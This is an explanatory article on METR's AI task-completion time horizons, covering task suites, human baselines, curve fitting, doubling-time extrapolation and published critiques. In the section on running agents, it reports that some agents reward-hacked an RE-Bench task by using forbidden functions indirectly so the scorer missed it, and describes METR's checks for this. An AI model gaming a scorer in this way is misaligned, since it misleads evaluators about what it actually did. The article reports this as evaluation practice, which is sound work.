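# Extrapolating AI task-completion time horizons to forecast the automation of software work

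## What is a time horizon, and how can it forecast the automation of software work?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks and ran models from 2019 to 2025 on the same set. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over that period. Extrapolating this trend gives an estimate of when AI systems will complete software projects that take a human engineer a month. The paper concluded that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems would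 be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours, about 91 times as long, so reaching it would take about six and a half doublings. At seven months each, that is a little under four years. The paper's central estimate, from a line through all the models and not just o3, is mid-2029. The best models' horizons have since grown much longer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

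### What the terms mean

An agent is an AI model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The agent works in a computer environment until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or amount of text.

Human time is how long a skilled person needs for a task when starting without prior knowledge of the project. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. Because the professionals don't know the project beforehand, METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An engineer who already knows the code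 would often be quicker.

METR also restricts what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

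An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to each agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, called the success threshold. That length is the agent's time horizon. The threshold is usually 50%, and "time horizon" without a percentage means the 50% horizon. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best agents' time horizon to double.

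The forecast usually targets a horizon of one work-month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it for two reasons. First, Richard Ngo, who writes about forecasting AI, had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month would also exceed them at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Ngo was writing about AI that is general across most cognitive work, whereas METR's forecast covers only software tasks. Second, new employees finish onboarding and start producing value after roughly a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project's background the way an employee does.

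Three tasks from the 2025 paper give a feel for the scale:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing CUDA kernels (custom programs for graphics chips) | 8 hours |

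GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, slightly less than the time a person needs for the shell-script question. In 2025, o3 had a horizon about twice as long as the data conversion task. The CUDA task in the bottom row takes a person 9,600 times as long as the task in the top row, and a work-month is 21 times as long as the CUDA task. The longest tasks in the 2025 set took about 30 hours, so the forecast extended well beyond anything METR had measured.

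### Why measure in human time?

AI researchers usually report a benchmark result as the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. This works badly over long periods because models soon approach the maximum score. The benchmark can then no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones, so researchers move to a harder test. A score of 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one cannot be plotted on the same graph. Kwa and colleagues point out that no ordinary benchmark usefully measures both GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025. They also object that benchmark designers often pick questions because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people.

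Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, in a unit that means something outside the test. It also lets the designers add harder tasks later without starting a new one.

Forecasting with time horizons depends on a link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, and METR's data show a strong one. The logarithm of human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success across tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of its 2025 results, reports that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take humans under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take over about four hours. METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, since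 long tasks have more steps.

This pattern comes from one collection of tasks and may not hold in others. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, pointed to SWE-Lancer as an exception. OpenAI built this benchmark from freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should track the hours an engineer needs, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

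The time scale has no upper limit, but any particular set of tasks can only measure up to a point, and somebody has to build and time the tasks needed to go further. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents solved so much of it that it barely measured their limit. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

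The idea of a time horizon predates METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo, who in 2023 proposed grading AI systems by a time *t*. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each. Kwa and colleagues also mention similar concepts in two 2020 reports by researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power suffices to match the brain's performance on tasks, and judged 10¹⁵ operations per second more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, drew on that work to ask when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system, using a model in which learning longer tasks takes more computing power. Both reports start from the inputs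 to AI, whereas METR started by timing a set of tasks.

### What a horizon does not mean

People often misinterpret METR's plot of time horizons against model release dates, according to MIT Technology Review coverage summarised in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR has answered the same questions about the plot many times.

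The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would take to do the task, not how long the agent can run on its own. An agent that ran all night on a problem and failed would not extend its horizon. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code quickly and partly because they take fewer actions. They can often produce in one go what a person builds up by trial, and they have less to look up. Kwa describes a horizon as a measure of the serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

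An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks shorter than two hours. At a 50% threshold, it fails about half the time on tasks right at its horizon. Its success varies both between tasks and between runs of the same task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

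Running GPT-5 again may help with a task on which its results vary, but is unlikely to help where every earlier run has failed. People who delegate a task usually want it to succeed more than half the time. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 80% success at only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Even an 80% success rate may be too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot; Kwa suggests that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human labour to fix.

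An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. In a follow-up study that Kwa cites, they were about 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires operating a computer by sight. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, so an established employee would finish an eight-hour task in less than a day. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically, and METR found that agents do worse on such messier work.

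### From measurements to a date

Forecasting when AI agents could complete month-long software projects takes four steps. Forecasters measure how long tasks take humans and how often agents succeed at them, fit a curve to each agent's results to estimate its horizon, extend the trend in horizons to 167 hours (about a month of work), and interpret what a 167-hour horizon would mean for actual software work. Any one step can go wrong while the other three are sound, and errors in some steps affect the forecast much more than errors in others.

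Errors in measuring human time have little effect on the forecast if every task's time is off by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. On an exponential trend, a constant factor shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, and 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 2025 pace. METR similarly calculated that horizons wrong by a factor of ten would change the date by only about two years. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one possible cause, stronger people attempting the harder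 tasks, but it can't be tested with the public data.

The fitting step also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. AI that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly in the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, even if METR had timed every person perfectly.

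Extending the trend is the most obviously speculative step. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best horizon at the end of that year. The pace from 2019 through 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written less than two months after the forecasts, Cotra (2026) judged those for software engineering much too conservative. Cotra still did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its error range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the task suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks.

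Even if the first three steps all go well and an agent reaches a time horizon of 167 hours, someone still has to decide what that would mean. Kwa noted in January 2026 that all of METR's tasks were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. He asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager throughout a three-year project, or could do that person's job with no supervision at all. He said the question had no right answer because METR had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a human. The same question applies to a one-month project.

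## How is an agent's time horizon measured?

METR calculates a doubling time from test results in two stages. It first estimates each agent's horizon from a fitted curve, as described earlier. It then plots the horizons of many agents against their models' release dates and fits a straight line. Both calculations are short, and most of the effort goes into writing the tasks, paying people to do them while being timed, and running the agents.

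### The tasks

METR now calls its 2025 suite Time Horizon 1.0. It combines three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |
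| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps from software work |

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. A person or an agent can do every task entirely by typing commands into a terminal. METR designed most of the tasks to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, and had a person complete each one at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

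The RE-Bench tasks are closer to small research projects. In one, the table that a language model uses to turn words into numbers has been scrambled, and the goal is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. In another, the goal is to find the best balance between model size and training length for a training run, using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of that run's computing power.

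Kwa and colleagues added SWAA because the other two collections were too hard for old models. GPT-3 passed nothing in either, and GPT-2 could not take in enough text at once to run in METR's scaffold, so they gave it a score of zero. Without easier tasks the trend would have started in 2023, and an early version that started there had very wide error bars. On SWAA, GPT-2 succeeds 40% of the time and GPT-3 65%. In a typical task, the model picks which of four files most likely contains a password, and one of the choices is "credentials.txt". In others, it picks the team that should investigate an alert, fills in a missing word of code, or works out a sum.

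The SWAA questions could have biased the trend if their writers had picked ones on which old models happened to do well or badly. To prevent this, METR wrote 71 questions before running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. Most SWAA questions take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes, so the suite is poor at measuring horizons between those lengths.

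By late 2025 the suite had too few long tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and agents were improving quickly. METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA, according to a METR note on its modelling assumptions (2026). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, counts 155 tasks in both the original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. It finds 41,629 agent runs in the first data release and 24,008 in the second, with only 1,707 in common. The larger suite still had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR introduced another, Time Horizon 2, in November 2026.

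METR keeps about 85% of the 1.1 tasks private, so that AI developers cannot train on them by accident or on purpose.

### Timing the people

A baseline is a timed human attempt at a task, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. For HCAST, METR hired the professionals described earlier, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio, reviewed the recordings for cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

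On RE-Bench, METR gave human baseliners eight hours to score as high as they could on each task, so every task counts as eight hours long. The baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that agents have to match.

SWAA needed its own timing method because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing, which hardly matters for a two-hour task but can be longer than a two-second task itself. METR's own staff answered the questions in a purpose-built web app, whose timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR collected three or four timings per question.

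Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of the 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but only 286 of the 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

Where several people succeed at an HCAST task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Baseline times are roughly log-normal, so taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

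METR also leaves failed attempts out of the calculation, which is harder to defend, because a capable person failing after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. But Kwa and colleagues thought that many of the failures had little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also rewarded making a quick guess or quitting early to start a more promising task. With failures left out, the remaining times come from people who were fast or lucky, so the human times are probably too short. The problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed.

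Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were an agent. It was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that they exclude the failures, and warn against comparing it directly with agents' horizons.

METR has no usable baseline for some tasks, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. Researchers then estimate the human time from similar tasks or informal test runs, sometimes with an expert's help. They did this for 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite. The share has since grown to 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. As ErnestScribbler points out, METR then treats every human time as exact, whether it comes from several baselines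 or from an estimate.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks that don't count towards its horizon. Staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as badly formatted commands. If they used the test tasks for this, they could tailor the scaffold to those tasks.

METR then launches six independent runs on every test task, according to its measurements page. The 2025 paper used about eight. In the simplest scaffold, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. The cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

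OpenAI's o1 used tools poorly in this scaffold, so METR gave it a different scaffold, Triframe. At each step, o1 proposed six possible commands, three based on a plan and three not. It then rated all six twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the best average rating.

A time horizon therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold might extend it. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound. Only o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet got two to three engineer-weeks of tuning, and other models got much less. The token limits probably mattered little, since most models stopped improving well before reaching them. METR could also have spent much more on each attempt in other ways, since over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have paid an engineer at $143.61 an hour.

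After the runs finish, METR checks that the agent had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the scorer without doing the task as intended. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent must build a text-prediction model without using certain functions from a standard programming library. Some agents used the forbidden functions indirectly, in a way the scoring program could not detect. METR searches the records of the runs for such cases with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score. A full evaluation of around 1,000 runs could in theory take a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure or the tasks break and METR has to restart runs.

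Each run must then count as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Other HCAST tasks have a sliding score, and an agent passes if it reaches the target that METR gave the baseliners. On RE-Bench, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours.

Reducing each score to a pass or fail loses information, because a near miss counts the same as no progress. Kwa and colleagues tried using the continuous scores directly, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They concluded that this method overstates recent models' horizons, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 50% than to match human performance half the time.

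### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits this equation to them:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- p is the predicted probability that the agent passes a task.
- t is the task's human time.
- h is the agent's time horizon, which the fit estimates.
- β is the slope, which the fit also estimates. The larger it is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
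- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

For a task exactly as long as h, the two logarithms are equal, so their difference is zero. Multiplying by β still gives zero, and σ(0) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, whatever the slope β, which makes h the 50% horizon.

The equation is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. With natural logarithms, it becomes:

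p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of passing. The odds are 1 to 1 (50%) at the horizon h, 1 to 2 (33%) on a task twice as long, and 2 to 1 (67%) on a task half as long. If β is 2, each doubling divides the odds by four, so the chance of success falls from 50% at h to 20% at 2h. The same curve also gives horizons at stricter success thresholds, such as 80%.

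METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice this means maximising the following sum over all tasks:

Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

Here S is the share of runs that the agent passed on a task, and w is a weight METR gives the task. A confident prediction that turns out wrong incurs a large penalty. For example, if the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, log(1 − p) is a large negative number.

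Until March 2026, METR's code also included a term that penalised steep slopes. METR describes this as a mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would also change these horizons, mostly lowering them.

The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long each task takes humans and estimates only the agents' ability, so the result is in minutes and hours rather than an abstract ability score. METR can also fit each agent separately, so adding a new agent does not change the horizons of earlier ones.

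### An invented example

Suppose an agent attempts five equally weighted tasks, eight times each. The task lengths and results in this table are invented. The last column gives the best-fitting curve's predictions.

| Human time | Runs passed | Observed pass rate | Fitted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 6 of 8 | 75% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 5 of 8 | 63% | 55% |
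| 8 hours | 2 of 8 | 25% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 0 of 8 | 0% | 5% |

Maximum likelihood gives h ≈ 2.4 hours and β ≈ 1.15. For the eight-hour row, the predicted odds of success are (2.4 / 8)^1.15 ≈ 0.25, which is a probability of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

The agent's 2.4-hour horizon comes from a curve fitted to all five results, although the agent never attempted a task of that length. The curve passes near every result without matching any exactly, so results on very short and very long tasks also affect the horizon. METR's actual fits work the same way, with 228 tasks.

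### Similar tasks and error bars

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks. In one family, the agent makes crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make a 3×3 crossword is more likely than usual to be able to make a 5×5 one, so two crossword tasks provide less information than two unrelated tasks. Families in the 1.1 suite range from one task to 20, and the large ones would dominate if every task had equal weight.

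METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family, instead of 16 times. The square root is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

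The choice of tasks matters much more. METR treats its tasks as a sample from a larger pool that it could have written, and a different sample would have given a different horizon. It estimates this variation with a bootstrap, drawing a new data set at random from its results, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

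METR makes each draw by sampling task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Some families appear two or three times in a draw and others are missing. The 2025 paper used 10,000 draws, and Kwa says reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the confidence intervals.

Drawing only the runs would make the intervals far too narrow, because repeated runs on one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. After an agent has failed a task five times, a sixth attempt adds little information, much less than an attempt at a new task would.

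The resulting intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes in a note for METR that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The 95% interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of task families, tasks and runs, and leaves out any errors in the human times and any doubt about the shape of the curve.

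Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all agents face the same tasks. If METR wrote unusually easy four-hour tasks, every agent capable of attempting them would get a longer horizon. An error like this raises many points on the plot together, so it affects the slope of a line through them less than it affects their heights. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

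### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend comes from a second regression, which uses one horizon and one release date per model:

log h = a + b × release date

METR fits this line by ordinary least squares, which chooses a and b to minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, because equal steps in time multiply the horizon by equal factors. The doubling time is log 2 / b. If the invented agent above had a predecessor from a year earlier with a horizon of 36 minutes, its horizon of 2.4 hours would be four times as long. That is two doublings in 12 months, or a doubling time of six months. With more than two models, the line averages out their deviations from the trend.

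Across the 12 frontier models in the 2025 paper, the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, the paper's headline result. The same three-level bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The ordinary least squares fit weights every model equally, however uncertain its horizon, but Kwa and colleagues report that other weightings hardly change the slope.

A model's release date is the day its lab first announced it publicly. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the original models' release dates. METR does not test every model. It gives priority to models whose horizons it needs for assessing risks from autonomous AI, and it warns readers on its page not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR listed GPT-5.5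 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon.

The estimate of a model's horizon doesn't use its release date. If a lab had held a model back for a year, its horizon would be the same, and its point would sit further to the right on a plot against release date. The curve fitting therefore doesn't make later models look better or push the points towards a straight line. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding, although they dispute some of the individual horizons.

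Keeping the two stages separate makes the method easy to follow but loses some information, because the trend line uses only one number per AI model and ignores how uncertain that number is. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a single statistical model covering both stages could use the data more efficiently. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, takes this approach by fitting a Bayesian version of item response theory to the 1.1 data, though it describes the two-stage method as getting the main result right.

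## How far can the human times and the fitted curve be trusted?

The forecast takes the best agents' current time horizon and its doubling time from METR's results. If the human times are all off by the same factor, only the current horizon is affected. If the error grows with task length, the doubling time is affected too, and the extrapolation repeats that error with every further doubling.

### A constant error and a growing one

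In METR's equation, an agent's chance of success depends on human time t only through the ratio h / t, where h is the agent's horizon. If every human time is multiplied by the same factor c, the best-fitting h is also multiplied by c, and the slope β does not change. This adds log c to every log h, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope b, so the doubling time, log 2 / b, does not change either.

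The agents in this table are invented, and their measured horizons quadruple every year.

| Release | Measured horizon | True horizon if all human times are 3 times too long | True horizon if the error grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Year 1 | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Year 2 | 4 hours | 80 minutes | 1 hour |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |

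If the human times are accurate for tasks recorded at 15 minutes, but double the true time for those recorded at one hour and four times the true time for those recorded at four hours, then half of the apparent doublings in the time horizon over that range come from the timing error.

Timing errors that grow with task length distort the trend less when the tasks span a wider range of lengths. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest human times were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those 13 doublings would be spurious, and a measured doubling time of 7 months should be about 7.6. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa cited this wide range to argue that even timing errors correlated with task length would not affect the doubling time much.

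The same twofold error matters much more over a short stretch of the trend. Going from one hour to twelve hours takes only 3.6 doublings, so the error would make the true doubling time 39% longer than the measured one. Kwa concedes a version of this point, which he credits to his METR colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baseline, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for those tasks are systematically too high or too low.

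### How noisy are the human times?

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry measured the random error in human times using tasks that several people had completed. Barry found that about 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, so a task that took one baseliner two hours could easily be a 40-minute task or a six-hour one. With three baselines, the factor shrinks to a little under two. Where METR had estimated a task's length before anyone completed it, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

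That is a lot of noise for any one task, but random errors partly cancel across a suite of tasks. Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the baselines had minimal impact on METR's results. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, refitted METR's public data using a model that allowed for errors in the human times, and found that assuming larger errors changed little.

The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, whose code is in a public repository belonging to Ofir Reich, supports the same conclusion. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is at most about three weeks for a doubling time of seven months.

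METR's decision to drop failed human attempts makes agents look somewhat less capable than they would otherwise. A statistician can instead treat the time someone spent before giving up as a lower bound on the task's length. Counting failures in the reanalysis raised horizons by 28% to 47%, a change in the direction Kwa had expected. At seven months per doubling, that increase would bring the forecast date forward by two and a half to four months.

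*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failures differently. It fits a success curve to the baseliners as well, and defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. When two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way, so a human curve about 70% as steep as the agents' curves would be enough to produce the faster figure. The method also depends heavily on the baseliners' failure rate, which METR considers misleading.

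The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR timed or estimated too high, because an error that lengthens a task's recorded time also moves it toward the top of the range. The errors therefore don't cancel out there, and an agent that passes these tasks gets credit for more human work than it did. Barry tried two corrections. The first, capping every human time at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The second adds extra noise to the human times, refits the curve many times to see how far the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

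Barry doesn't trust either correction very far. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, so the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. But the noise didn't substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is roughly right, noise accounts for about two thirds of a doubling in the newest part of the trend.

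### Who the baseliners were and what they earned

The harshest criticism of the baselines is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026). Witkin counts about three successful baselines per HCAST task. The baseliners were 140 engineers who made about four attempts each. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that this group is too small and unrepresentative to support generalisations about software engineers, let alone about "humans".

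Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more. Baseliners received $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that averages two hours, a baseliner earning $100 an hour would get $100 for succeeding, another $200 for being fastest, and $100 for every extra hour of work. Someone with no hope of being fastest would therefore earn more by working slowly.

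That argument only works if the baseliner has no other task to move on to. If another task is waiting, they earn the same hourly wage whether or not they finish early, and finishing early gets them to the next bonus sooner. The scheme also gave people a reason to quit hard tasks early, so it could have biased the times in either direction, and Witkin does not measure its effect.

Witkin has better evidence on expertise. METR gave some real issues from its own code to baseliners and to the engineers who maintain that code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin concludes that a task METR records as five hours might take a suitable expert only one, which would make agents look more capable than they are. This is partly a dispute about definitions, because METR intends its human times to describe someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' success on these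 issues fitted the baseliners' times and was worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so the baseliners' times are the better guide to agents' performance on METR's scale. The horizon is still much shorter when measured in the hours of an engineer who knows the code, which is the relevant measure for judging whether an agent could replace that engineer.

Many readers told Witkin that such errors would shift the whole plot without changing its slope. Witkin replied that experts would probably save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would compress the range of human times and lengthen the doubling time. By the calculation above, if experts were no faster on the shortest tasks and 18 times faster on the longest, a doubling time of 7 months over METR's full range would become about 10. That is a serious error, and it would delay the forecast further by making today's horizon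 18 times shorter, but horizons would still be growing exponentially.

In his note, Kwa answers METR's critics in general, without naming Witkin. He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions for human time could change horizons by more than 25%. He also says that METR did only enough work to get a sufficiently robust result, because building and timing tasks was expensive. He thinks this was enough to estimate the long-run slope, which he considers more important than any one model's horizon.

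Witkin rejects even that. In a comment under the article on Transformer, a publication about AI, Witkin told a reader that the graph should not change anyone's views at all, because the noise hides how fast AI is improving. The November 2026 reanalysis is strong evidence that random noise does not hide this. But the reanalysis uses the same baseliners, so it cannot settle who METR should have recruited.

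### Errors that affect long tasks most

The estimated human times are more worrying than the measured ones because, as Cotra notes, METR more often had to estimate the length of long tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes where one such estimate came from. Nobody completed the contributor's task in a timed baseline, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had to recruit. Both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but does not trust the estimates in general.

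The same contributor points out that METR mostly stopped baselines at eight hours. Someone who would have finished in ten hours counts as a failure and drops out of the average, so the baseline times for hard tasks are probably too short. If the estimates for long tasks are too long for the reasons above, the two errors partly offset each other, but only by chance, and the balance changes as the share of estimated tasks grows.

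Other errors would mean the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, they finished those tasks faster than the people on the easier tasks would have, so METR underestimates how long the harder tasks take and how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

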